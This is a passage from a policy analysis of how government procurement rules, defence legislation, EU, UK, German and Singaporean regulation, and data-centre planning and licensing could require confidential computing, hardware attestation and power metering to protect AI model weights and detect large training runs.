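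The government alleged that the companies had billed for work while knowing that they fell short of the contract's security terms. It did not need to allege that anyone had stolen data. A supplier that claimed to run every accelerator in confidential mode, and knew that it didn't, would face the same legal risk. The case began with a lawsuit by ILC's former director of cybersecurity, who will receive $2.35 million. A buyer that cannot afford many inspections may get some help from the supplier's own engineers, who could report violations in the same way.

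### Section 1513 of the US defence act

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is the closest thing to a purchasing law for AI hardware security. This part of the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on December 18, 2025, orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems the department acquires.

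The framework must cover insider threats, staff training, tampering, supply-chain risks such as counterfeit parts and poisoned data, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data. It must also cover day-to-day security management, including continuous monitoring and incident reporting, and evaluate commercial platforms for that monitoring. Requirements rise with the risk, and the most capable systems take priority. The strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and military command.

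Section 1513 doesn't mention confidential computing or attestation, but it could accommodate both, since attestation helps against counterfeit parts and some tampering, and confidential computing helps against theft by a data centre's staff. Its definition of covered technology lists model weights, source code and training data but not accelerators, although the list is open-ended. The section also covers companies that only store or host a model for the Pentagon, so it could apply to the commercial data centres where confidential computing would matter most.

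The continuous monitoring in section 1513 concerns the security of the Pentagon's own AI systems. A regulator would learn nothing from it about a contractor's other training runs.

Congress requires the Secretary, after developing the framework, to amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the federal purchasing rules, "or take other similar action" that makes contractors follow the framework. The framework must also, as far as feasible, extend existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how defence contractors protect sensitive information. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CMMC for AI?* (2026), reads this as an instruction to put the framework into both the DFARS and CMMC. The statute is a little looser, and a Secretary who disliked CMMC could use that leeway to avoid it.

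Neither the framework nor the contract rules have a deadline. The only fixed date was June 16, 2026, when the Secretary was due to give the congressional defence committees an update, which section 1513 does not require the Pentagon to publish. The history of CMMC suggests that progress may be slow. As Crowell & Moring note, it began with a provision in the act for 2020 and took effect only in late 2025.

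A companion provision, the U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), has firmer dates. It gave the department 180 days to write a security policy for its AI systems and required a report on threats and security measures by August 31, 2026. The act also directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Technical detail on accelerators could fit better in that guidance than in a contract rule, because the agency can revise the guidance without reopening contracts.

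Before imposing any hardware requirement, the Secretary must also weigh the security gained against how much the requirement would slow AI development and deployment. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) contrast this duty with a January 2026 strategy memo from the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, which contains the line "speed wins". They expect the department to favour speed unless Congress presses it to do otherwise. A rule that began with inference would be easier to defend, because confidential mode slows training more than it slows well-tuned inference.

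### The scheme that was meant to carry it

CMMC combines three of the six places. It is a certification scheme, a company needs a current status to win the contract, and the company must confirm every year that it still complies. Holland & Knight's *CMMC Goes Live* sets out the three levels. At level 1 a company assesses itself. At level 2 it either assesses itself or hires a certified outside assessor, depending on the contract. At level 3 a government centre does the assessment.

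CMMC examines the contractor's information systems, not the goods it delivers, and it exempts purchases that consist only of commercial off-the-shelf items. A Pentagon office buying standard accelerator servers for its own building therefore could not rely on CMMC and would have to require confidential mode in the technical specification.

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase II of CMMC, which would have required outside audits for many level 2 contracts from November. About 80,000 companies were expected to need one, according to Poireault's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (2026). The Department of Defense then told contracting officers to remove or revise CMMC requirements in new and existing contracts, through a department-wide change to the purchasing rules, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part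 40* (2026). Self-assessment remains, as does the duty to follow NIST's general list of 110 security requirements. In late October, the task force reviewing CMMC outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Section 1513 therefore points towards a scheme that has, for now, lost most of its outside inspectors. That is a problem for requirements such as locked rooms and staff vetting, which someone has to check in person. It matters less for confidential computing, because the buyer's own verifier can check a signed attestation in seconds without sending an assessor. Attestation is one of the few checks on the Pentagon's AI contractors that would cost less than the auditing it replaces, though it would replace only a small part of an audit.

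MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that in a summer 2026 survey by the assessment firm Redspin, 78% of contractors either held an outside level 2 certificate or were still working towards certification. Only 23% of prime contractors were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. Redspin sells these assessments, and companies that care about certification were probably more likely to answer. Even so, large contractors can evidently keep enforcing a government's requirement for a while after the government has dropped it.

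### Other American clauses and bills

The Pentagon's other recent rules deal with related matters. An instruction on AI-assisted software development, in force since September 8, 2026, lets staff working on proprietary software use only AI services built to the department's AI cybersecurity guide. Those services must also let designated officials audit and monitor how they are used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This monitoring duty covers only the Pentagon's own use of a service, not the rest of the data centre.

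A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, could affect who holds the keys under a confidential-computing clause. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* explains that national security agencies must use contract terms to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they rely on. An AI company that controlled the key to its own model, as in the NIST draft, could stop a military system by refusing to release the key after a restart. To satisfy the memorandum, an agency would probably have to run the key service itself or make the company deposit a copy of the key. Either arrangement would give AI companies less control over their weights than confidential computing gives them in the commercial market, and some may object.

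Civilian agencies now have a general AI clause. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, applies it to solicitations issued from October 19, 2026, if a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The first draft, in March, heavily restricted foreign components. GSA narrowed the clause twice after industry complained, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). A hardware requirement could meet similar opposition.

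Contractors must check that subcontractors can protect government data, and Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that contractors may rely on subcontractors' "attestations" to do so. An attestation here is a company's own statement about itself. A drafter who wants a cryptographic signature from a chip should write "hardware attestation" and define it, because otherwise a supplier may be able to comply by sending a letter.

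The GSA clause also lets companies use FedRAMP documents as evidence. FedRAMP assesses cloud services against NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and an agency can rely on an existing authorisation instead of repeating the assessment. A new FedRAMP control would therefore apply to far more purchases than a new clause in one contract, so it would be an attractive way to introduce the attestation requirement that Petrie and colleagues propose. At present, a cloud service can hold a FedRAMP authorisation without running any accelerator in confidential mode.

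Another proposal before Congress, Senate bill S. 5601, would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they prevent theft of and tampering with model weights. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover companies that have at least $100 million in defence AI contracts and either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. They would have to recertify their reports every 90 days and notify the Pentagon of acute risks within 72 hours. The bill would require only disclosure, so a supplier could report that it uses no confidential computing and still comply.

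The House text of the 2027 defence act, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Its section 1513 concerns autonomous weapons and is separate from the section 1513 now in force. Congress had not settled the 2027 act by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

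### Europe scores, and Britain plans to buy early

The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 is a purchasing document, not a law. The Commission wrote it for its own tender for up to €180 million of cloud services over six years, and other public buyers can copy it. It sets a minimum requirement and also awards points, which avoids the scoring problem described above.

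The framework has eight objectives. A bid receives an assurance level from 0 to 4 for each one, and the Commission rejects any bid that falls below the minimum it has set. The remaining bids get a weighted score. Supply chain counts for 20%; strategic control, operations and technology for 15% each; legal exposure, data and AI, and security for 10% each; and environmental sustainability for 5%.

Confidential computing would count mainly under data and AI, where one factor is whether the customer alone controls cryptographic access to its data. A provider could meet that factor without a trusted execution environment, by letting customers hold the keys to their stored files while still processing the data unprotected. If confidential computing were one of five equally weighted questions under an objective worth 10% of the score, a perfect answer would add two points out of 100. A buyer who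 needs confidential computing should put it in the specification or tie it explicitly to the minimum assurance level.

The supply-chain objective may even discourage confidential computing. It rewards European origin in hardware and firmware, but the accelerators with the best-documented confidential modes come from an American company. A bidder could raise its sovereignty score by choosing hardware that protects the data less well from the bidder's own staff.

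The Cloud and AI Development Act could turn some of this into law. The Commission announced the act in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, mainly to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but also planned a common EU policy on how public administrations buy cloud services. The act's procurement provisions will not bind any buyer until the European Parliament and the Council adopt them. Until then, a ministry in the EU has to rely on the existing procurement directive for its authority.

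Britain has bought AI computing directly through the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for researchers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost about £225 million and contains 5,448 NVIDIA accelerators. The government has presented these purchases mainly as a way to add computing capacity, but they would also be a convenient place to try a confidential-computing clause, because the state pays for the machines, can schedule tests on them, and would learn from a failure without putting a hospital at risk.

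The government also plans a £150 million advance commitment to be the first customer for British companies developing AI hardware. This industrial policy is meant to give young chip companies a buyer they can show to investors. It is also the only one of the British instruments that suits hardware nobody makes yet, and the government could spend part of it on tamper-protected accelerators.

To commit in advance to buying a secure accelerator enclosure, the government would have to publish a test before anyone builds one. The test might require the enclosure to erase its keys within a stated time when an independent laboratory opens it, and to cool the chip properly under full load. The commitment would also need a price, a quantity, a deadline, and a rule for sharing the money if two companies succeed. The best-known advance commitment, a $1.5 billion pledge by donors in 2009 to buy pneumococcal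 vaccine for poor countries, led to large deliveries, but manufacturers were already close to a suitable vaccine when the donors signed. A secure accelerator enclosure is further from the market, so the government would probably need to fund prototypes as well.

### Three earlier rules on hardware security

Public buyers have demanded security hardware before, with mixed effects on what everyone else could buy.

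The Pentagon's rule on trusted platform modules (TPMs) is the closest precedent. A TPM is a small chip that stores keys and records measurements of the software a computer loads at start-up, much as an accelerator does for attestation. A July 2007 memorandum from the Pentagon's chief information officer required TPMs in newly bought computers, and DoD Instruction 8500.01 of 2014 repeated the requirement for devices from servers to phones. Both required TPMs only where the technology was available, and the instruction added the condition that the department's technical guides call for one.

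TPMs later became nearly universal in personal computers, and the decisive push came from Microsoft, which controlled what almost every PC maker had to build. Microsoft required a newer version of the chip in most new Windows 10 machines from July 2016, nine years after the Pentagon's memorandum, and made it a condition for running Windows 11 in 2021. The Pentagon's rule probably strengthened an existing trend, since makers of business laptops had been fitting TPMs for several years before 2007 and Microsoft had its own reasons to want them.

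The rule also had a gap. It required computers to have a TPM but did not by itself make anyone check the measurements, so an office could comply fully and gain little. A clause that requires accelerators "capable of" confidential computing has the same gap, because the supplier can deliver the capability and nobody has to switch it on.

FIPS 140 had a clearer effect. US federal agencies that protect sensitive information with cryptography must use modules that have passed its tests, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart have validated modules since 1995. In an early NIST survey of 164 modules, laboratories found security flaws in 80 during testing, before the products reached federal buyers with a certificate.

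The requirement also spread beyond federal agencies. ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard published in 2006, was developed from FIPS 140-2, and the current American version, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from that standard. Defence contractors are subject to the rule through NIST's list of 110 requirements, which calls for validated cryptography to protect sensitive information. The requirement spread partly because the test was the same for every agency, a laboratory could run it on a product before sale, and in 2002 Congress removed agencies' power to waive the requirement.

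Its weakness is that each certificate applies to a particular version of a module, and validation can take more than a year. A supplier that fixes a flaw may have to wait for the repaired version to be certified while the flawed one still holds a certificate. Accelerator firmware changes often, so a similar scheme for confidential computing would need a fast way to certify security updates.

Germany has gone furthest towards requiring confidential computing itself. Statutory health insurers must offer each member an electronic patient record, and gematik, the national agency for digital health, must approve the record systems. Gematik's specification requires patients' data to be processed in a *Vertrauenswürdige Ausführungsumgebung* (trusted execution environment). Health law and product approval make the specification binding, so insurers have to buy systems that meet it. Since 2025, insurers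 have created records for members who did not object, roughly 70 million people.

So a government can require confidential computing for a very large public service, and suppliers will build it. IBM and the Austrian company RISE, which supplied the systems, could use server processors already on sale. This made compliance far easier than it would be for a feature that needed a new chip. Any effect on the wider market is hard to find, and chip makers had little reason to change their designs because existing processors could meet the requirement.

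The German case also shows that an attacker can bypass the trusted execution environment without breaking it. In December 2024 the security researchers Bianca Kastl and Martin Tschirsich showed that they could reach patients' records through weaknesses in how organisations issued and managed health cards and practitioners' credentials, which led the system to treat them as authorised users. A ministry that copies the requirement should spend at least as much effort on controlling who can log in as on the trusted execution environment.

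### What procurement law allows

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement binds its parties, including the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, when the bodies they have listed make purchases above set values. Article X requires buyers to specify performance and function rather than design where appropriate, and to use international standards where these exist. A buyer may name a trademark or a particular producer only if there is no other sufficiently precise way to describe what it needs, and must then add words such as "or equivalent".

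Directive 2014/24, the EU's main procurement law, has similar rules in Article 42. The EU Court of Justice applied them strictly in *DYKA Plastics* (2025). A Belgian network operator had insisted on sewage pipes made of stoneware or concrete, and a maker of plastic pipes challenged the requirement. The Court held that a buyer cannot require a particular material without accepting equivalents, unless the need for that material follows inevitably from the subject of the contract.

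A clause that demanded NVIDIA's confidential mode by name would have the same problem as one that demanded stoneware pipe. The ministry should instead require that the operator cannot read data in the accelerator's memory and that an independent verifier can confirm this, and accept any design that passes the test. Even if only one maker passes today, this clause is easier to defend because competitors can qualify later without a change in the wording. The ministry should keep a record of why it needs each element. It can ask chip makers for technical advice, but the WTO agreement forbids taking advice on a specification from an interested company in a way that would preclude competition.

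The directive also requires award criteria and contract duties to relate to the subject of the contract. A ministry can therefore set requirements for the machines that process its patients' records, but it could not easily use the same contract to require meters in a supplier's other data halls. This is the main legal reason procurement suits confidential computing better than monitoring.

The US Congress can extend procurement conditions to a contractor's other operations. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Chinese telecommunications equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even if that use is unrelated to the government contract. In principle Congress could write a hardware-security rule the same way, but a contracting officer could not do so alone.

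Security exceptions loosen these limits. Article III of the WTO agreement lets a party take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests when buying arms, or in purchases indispensable for national security or defence. EU law also has an exception for essential security interests, but a government must show that less intrusive measures would not protect them. To exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems because of supply-chain risk, the Pentagon must likewise find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and it must notify Congress.

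A defence ministry hosting military models could rely on such an exception. A health ministry would find it hard to do so, but it shouldn't need an exception if its specification describes the functions it requires.

### How such requirements fail

Waivers can quickly undo a requirement that looks strict. The TPM rule applies only "where available", which lets a buyer conclude that a feature was unavailable whenever it would have delayed the purchase. The Pentagon's ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment for nuclear and homeland-defence missions is a better model. The Secretary of Defense can waive it only case by case and for a single year, and must certify to Congress that sufficient safeguards are in place and that the department is removing the equipment. A confidential-computing clause could copy the one-year limit and the plan for removal, with a named senior official taking the Secretary's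 role.

Specifications often fit only one supplier by accident, because the drafter copies terms from the market leader's manual, which is the clearest. The buyer can catch most of these cases by sending the draft to two or three competing makers and asking which requirements they could not meet and why. The buyer should distrust the answer of any maker that objects to everything.

Certified products can still have security flaws. In 2017 researchers found that a widely used software library from the chip maker Infineon generated weak keys, and that an attacker could in some cases work out the private key from the public one. The flaw affected TPMs and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Products containing it had passed FIPS 140 validation or Common Criteria certification, an international scheme for evaluating security products, because the laboratories had not found the flaw. A certificate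 can reasonably shorten the acceptance test for accelerators, but the buyer should still test the key service with non-compliant machines.

The best-documented failure is the exclusion of small bidders. Reuters' *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reported that small and medium-sized suppliers faced CMMC costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for an auditor, and that some were reconsidering defence work. At a congressional hearing in November 2026, the head of a five-person company said it had been quoted just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee, to prepare for and pass a level 2 assessment. The Pentagon gave such costs as its reason for suspending the audits, and the suspension weakened the protection of information at suppliers of all sizes.

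MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the witnesses wanted the Pentagon to mark clearly which information needs protection, because vague marking forces a company to secure everything it holds. They did not ask for weaker security, and two of them proposed secure online environments where suppliers could work on sensitive files without building their own systems. One witness said the reform task force had also concluded that clearer marking would do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

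Both ideas carry over to confidential computing. The ministry can limit its clause to patient records and the models that process them, and exclude the supplier's billing system. It can also run and pay for one verifier and one key service for all its contracts. A small company would still need to rent suitable machines and load approved software, which large cloud providers already make possible, but it would not have to build the checking system. EU law also helps such bidders. Under Article 44 of the directive, a buyer that asks for a certificate must accept equivalent ones. It must also consider other evidence, such as a technical file, from a bidder that could not get the certificate in time through no fault of its own.

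## Putting the requirement into data-centre permits

A public buyer can set rules for the machines it pays for but seldom for the rest of the data centre, whereas an authority that approves the data centre can in principle set rules for the whole site. However, a developer needs approvals from several bodies, and each may require only what its own law allows.

### Five kinds of approval

| Approval | Who decides | What a condition may concern | After opening |
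|---|---|---|---|
| Planning or zoning | A local council or board, or a minister for some very large English projects | Effects of using the land, such as noise, traffic and water use | Binds later owners too, but the authority can rarely tighten it |
| Environmental permit | An environmental regulator | Emissions and discharges, mostly from generators and cooling | Binds while the plant runs, and the regulator can usually revise it |
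| Grid connection | The network company, under an energy regulator's rules | Capacity, cost and how the site draws power | Binds while the connection agreement lasts |
| Foreign-investment clearance | A national minister or committee | Security risks that the investment creates | Binds the investor |
| Registration or operating licence | A national regulator | Whatever the statute names, such as security or energy use | Binds while the site operates, and the regulator can often change it |

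Environmental permits come with trained inspectors, but the permits don't cover the computing. Squire Patton Boggs' *AI data centres in the UK* explains that the UK has no single environmental permit for a data centre, because permits apply to the supporting equipment. A permit for standby generators deals mainly with pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, sulphur dioxide and dust, and gives the regulator no authority over the servers they power.

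An electricity network company has a better reason to care what the accelerators are doing, because sudden swings in their power draw, like those during Meta's Llama training run, can disturb the grid. The company could therefore ask for fast power readings for its own purposes, and the same readings are needed to detect training runs. It would still need legal authority to pass them to an AI regulator.

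Foreign-investment clearance is the ordinary approval best suited to requiring confidential computing, because its purpose is national security. CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, can make an investor sign an agreement that restricts access to data and provides for an outside monitor. Such an agreement could require attested accelerators in a data centre that holds sensitive models. But the condition has to address a risk that the investment creates, and a domestic company building its own data centre normally doesn't need this clearance.

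### The tests for a planning condition in England

In England, local councils decide most planning applications. National policy lets them attach a condition only if it is necessary, relevant to planning, relevant to the development, enforceable, precise and reasonable in all other respects. A council could try to use the ministry's purchasing clause as a planning condition, requiring every accelerator in a new data centre to run in confidential mode.

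The condition would be precise and relevant to the proposed development, but it would probably fail the test of relevance to planning, which deals with the use of land and its effects. A data centre looks the same and makes about the same noise whether or not it runs in confidential mode. The condition would also be hard to justify as necessary, because the council would have to argue that it should refuse permission without it.

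The Supreme Court took a strict view of relevance in *R (Wright) v Resilient Energy Severndale* (2019). A developer had offered to give part of a wind turbine's turnover to a local community fund, and the council wrote the offer into a condition. The Court held that the payment, however useful, served no planning purpose, and the developer lost its permission. A council that added a confidential-computing condition could therefore put the whole approval at risk.

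A council could cite the national policy that tells planners to consider security threats, but that policy supports conditions on fences and vehicle barriers much more clearly than conditions on chip settings. Government guidance also discourages conditions that repeat another regulator's requirements, so councils will have even less reason to act once a national regulator covers data-centre security.

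A power meter is easier to justify because planners already have to consider energy use. Osborne Clarke's *Planning, AI and cyber rule changes bring new risks* (2026) cites a court challenge to a very large data centre at Iver, in Buckinghamshire, as a warning to assess energy, water and carbon effects correctly. But the House of Lords held in *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980) that a condition must serve a planning purpose and not an ulterior one. If a council justified a meter on energy grounds and then used the readings to look for undeclared training runs, the operator would have a good case against it.

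Since January 2026, developers of some large data centres have been able to apply to the Secretary of State instead of a council, under the regime for nationally significant infrastructure. A minister is better placed than a council to weigh national security. The government plans a national policy statement for data centres. If the statement treated the theft of model weights as a concern at the largest sites, a security condition would have some basis in policy. The government had not opened the consultation on the statement as of June 2026, according to Osborne Clarke. A security condition imposed this way would apply only to new sites whose developers took the national route.

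### Zoning and its limits in the United States

American towns get their zoning powers from state law, which generally allows them to control land use for health, safety and the general welfare. Plymouth Township, near Philadelphia, is typical. When its council approves a conditional use, it may add conditions it considers reasonable and necessary to carry out the purposes of its zoning ordinance, according to Zoneomics' *Plymouth Township City Zoning Code*. A court would want to know how an unprotected accelerator harms the township. The theft of a leading model could do great damage, but it would harm the data centre's neighbours little more than anyone else.

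The Constitution adds a limit when a permit condition takes property or money. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Commission would let a family rebuild its beach house only if the public could walk across the land. The Commission argued that the new house would block the view of the sea, but the Supreme Court found no sufficient link between a blocked view and a footpath along the beach. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Court added that a demand must be roughly proportional to the project's impact. It later extended both requirements to demands for payment and, in 2024, to conditions set by legislation.

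A duty to switch on confidential mode takes neither land nor money in this sense, so a court might treat it as ordinary regulation and not apply the test. A condition that made the operator pay for a public verifier, or give the township permanent space for its instruments, would be more likely to trigger the test. The township could probably link a meter to the strain the project puts on the local grid, but it would struggle much more to link a search for dangerous training runs to anything that happens in the township.

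Federal law can also override local rules, and the risk is greatest for conditions that affect foreign customers. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires data centres to get a licence before supplying large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. A town that added its own checks on Chinese customers would risk having them struck down for the same reason as the Massachusetts law.

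Congress can go further and stop local governments from regulating a subject at all. In 1996 it barred them from refusing a mobile-phone mast because of its radio emissions if the mast meets federal limits. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws asked officials to draft a federal law overriding many of those laws, but not state laws on data-centre infrastructure, except through general permitting reform. An executive order can't bind Congress, so this only indicates what the administration wanted.

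A state legislature has broader powers than a township. It can regulate more than land use, so it could license large data centres directly and have an agency with technical staff run the licensing.

### What authorities demand now

No published data-centre permit is known to require confidential computing or on-chip monitoring. Such requirements could still exist in foreign-investment agreements, which governments usually keep confidential.

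Plymouth Township has one of the longest lists. The developer Brian O'Neill wants to turn ten buildings of a closed steel mill into a two-million-square-foot data centre, and the township gave him 43 demands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pennsylvania town lists 43 specific demands to approve new data center project*. O'Neill has no permit, so these are not yet permit conditions. The township's code does not allow data centres outright, so he needs a special exception, and the zoning board was still hearing his case in October 2026. Residents at the hearing objected to noise, vibration and emissions from gas and diesel generators, according to FOX 29's *Plymouth Township data center plan draws neighbor concerns over noise, emissions*.

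Elsewhere in Pennsylvania, Gregg Township has approved a data centre subject to 31 conditions. WKOK's *Gregg Township Approves Conditional Use For Data Center* lists their subjects as noise, water, emergency services and environmental protection. Penn Forest Township adopted a 45-page zoning amendment that its vice chairman called "as expansive as is legally possible". According to WVIA's *Penn Forest Twp. Supervisors approve regulations for data center development* (2026), the amendment sets a minimum lot of 30 acres, caps building heights, and requires a study of the project's power needs. Although Penn Forest's officials were trying to use all their powers, they still wrote rules about the building and its surroundings.

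New South Wales comes a little closer to regulating the computing itself. The state's planners expect applicants to show whether they comply with the NSW Government's *NSW Data Centre Guidelines* (2026), published in August, and then turn the applicants' commitments into binding conditions. The guidelines set targets for energy and water efficiency and limits on generator emissions. Under them, a data centre should also show that it can cut its grid demand by 25% for up to two hours, if possible by moving computing tasks to another time. A planning authority can therefore influence what accelerators do, as long as its reason concerns a local resource.

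The guidelines also call for smart energy and water meters, with data going to the government for infrastructure planning. They don't specify how often the meters should take readings. Australia's electricity market settles in five-minute intervals. A meter that recorded only once per interval would be too slow for the training-run detector of Kimpson and colleagues, which needs 600 readings in that time. An authority that might later want faster readings should ask for a capable meter at the start, because the extra cost is small compared with replacing the meter.

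The European Union already requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every year on energy and water use, waste heat, renewable energy, and general measures of server and storage capacity. They do not have to report how many accelerators they hold or what they run on them. The European Commission had planned to add an efficiency rating scheme and minimum performance standards, but put the package on hold after industry objected, as Osborne Clarke notes. Even the full package would have given regulators information only about efficiency, not AI.

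Malaysia's plan is closest to the register in the monitoring clause. On November 12, 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the government was considering such a law, but The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), citing the national news agency, reports that it had decided to legislate.

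Johari announced the plan at a ministry event and later told a newspaper in writing that it would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. The ministry's formal statement of November 24 concerned companies on a US blacklist, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, so disclosure is not yet mandatory.

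The aim is to stop companies from importing restricted chips and sending them on to other countries. A count of imports would help little unless inspectors could match it to particular chips. The minister did not say whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers or whether anyone would inspect the sites.

Power data are too imprecise to show how many accelerators a data centre holds. A recent accelerator draws very roughly 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so ten megawatts of computing could mean anywhere from about 5,500 to 7,700 accelerators. Many operators may not know the number either. An analyst told The Straits Times that companies that rent out space and power often have little view of who ultimately uses the computing, and that most have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients.

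### Laws written for the security of data centres

A statute on critical infrastructure avoids most of these problems, because it can name security as its purpose and cover existing sites. It also gives the work to a national regulator. The drafter mainly needs to check that its definitions cover the accelerators as well as the building.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill shows the difficulty. The government introduced it in November 2025, and at the start of December 2026 it was close to becoming law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to take up the bill again on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

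The bill would make data centres an essential service under existing security regulations, with the communications regulator Ofcom in charge. According to the UK government's *Data centres*, it would cover sites with at least one megawatt of rated IT load, meaning the power supplied to the computing equipment in normal operation. The threshold is ten megawatts for a company that runs a data centre solely for its own needs. On the estimate above, an AI developer could run more than 5,000 accelerators in its own building without reaching that threshold.

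Operators must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect the network and information systems on which their service relies. The bill defines that service as providing the building, power, cooling, connections and security. Where tenants bring their own servers, the operator's systems include door controls and cooling software, but the accelerators belong to the tenants. Ofcom could therefore fully enforce the duty without checking whether any accelerator was in confidential mode.

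A confidential-computing duty would fit cloud companies better, because they control their own machines and the existing regulations already cover them as digital services. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* notes that the digital-service and data-centre categories may overlap when a cloud company runs its own data centres, and that Microsoft has asked Parliament to remove the overlap. A drafter should settle which regulator checks attestations so that two regulators don't ask for different evidence.

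The bill leaves detailed duties to secondary legislation, which ministers can make without a new act of Parliament. They could use it to require attestation, for example from cloud companies that hold model weights above a certain value. Ministers would still have to show that the duty concerned the security of the regulated service. A requirement to report training runs would be harder to justify on that basis, since a company can train a dangerous model on secure machines.

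Ministers would also get a power to direct individual companies, which the UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities* describes as a response to imminent or live threats to national security. During the committee stage, the MP David Chadwick moved an amendment to let these directions require a company to remove, disable or modify hardware (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*, 2026). Even with that amendment, the power would be better suited to an emergency, such as a flaw that lets attackers forge attestations, than to a permanent standard for a whole industry.

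Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 has been in force for longer and contains a better model for monitoring. The government can order operators of the few systems that the minister has declared nationally significant to send technical information about those systems to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency. If an operator can't do so itself, the government can make it install software that does. The information must not include personal data. The government can therefore require a private company to let a state agency watch how its computers are running, although the purpose is to detect attacks, not to classify workloads.

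But the act covers data storage and processing mainly when the customer is a government or another critical-infrastructure operator, so a site that only trains models for its owner might fall outside it. Australia would need to widen the definition before the monitoring power was much use for AI.

The act also lets the minister direct a company to reduce a security risk, but only after the minister has tried to negotiate and the domestic intelligence agency has issued an adverse security assessment. In March 2026, the Department of Home Affairs proposed broader powers that would let the government act before a threat developed. *Regulating the data centre boom* (Boulougouris, Earl and colleagues, 2026) explains that these include controls on a company's governance, such as stopping certain shareholders from voting on decisions that affect security. The proposals mostly address who controls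 an asset. They would help keep a hostile owner away from a data centre's security settings, but someone would still have to specify those settings.

A 2024 regulation under the NIS2 directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, already sets detailed security rules for data-centre and cloud companies. The rules require a policy on cryptography that covers data at rest and in transit. They do not mention data during processing, which confidential computing protects. The Commission could add it by amending a few words of the regulation, without reopening the directive.

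The Cloud and AI Development Act could have a similar effect through the customers. On November 12, 2026, the European Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed that private companies in critical sectors should also have to assess which of their activities need a higher cloud assurance level. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, the duty would apply to the critical activity, not the whole company. The proposal is a draft amendment to a draft law, and it would help confidential computing only if the assurance levels came to require it.

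Singapore has gone further than the others by requiring data centres themselves to be licensed. Parliament passed its Digital Infrastructure Bill in October 2026. *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), from the digital ministry, MDDI, describes two licences. One, for security and resilience, covers major cloud providers and data centres of at least ten megawatts that serve other companies. The other, for energy efficiency, covers every data centre of at least three megawatts.

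An AI developer that trained models only in its own building would need the efficiency licence but not the security licence. This exemption makes sense in a law meant to keep banks and hospitals online, since nobody else loses service if the developer's machines fail. But a government that copied the Singaporean law to protect model weights or monitor large training runs would have to remove the exemption.

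### Permits that outlive the hardware

A planning permission has no fixed end date and passes to each new owner of the land, so a data centre may operate under the same conditions for 30 years. Cloud companies typically write servers off over five or six years, so the building would hold five or six successive fleets of accelerators in that time. A clause written today would probably be useless for most of them, because it would refer to security features and algorithms that were no longer in use.

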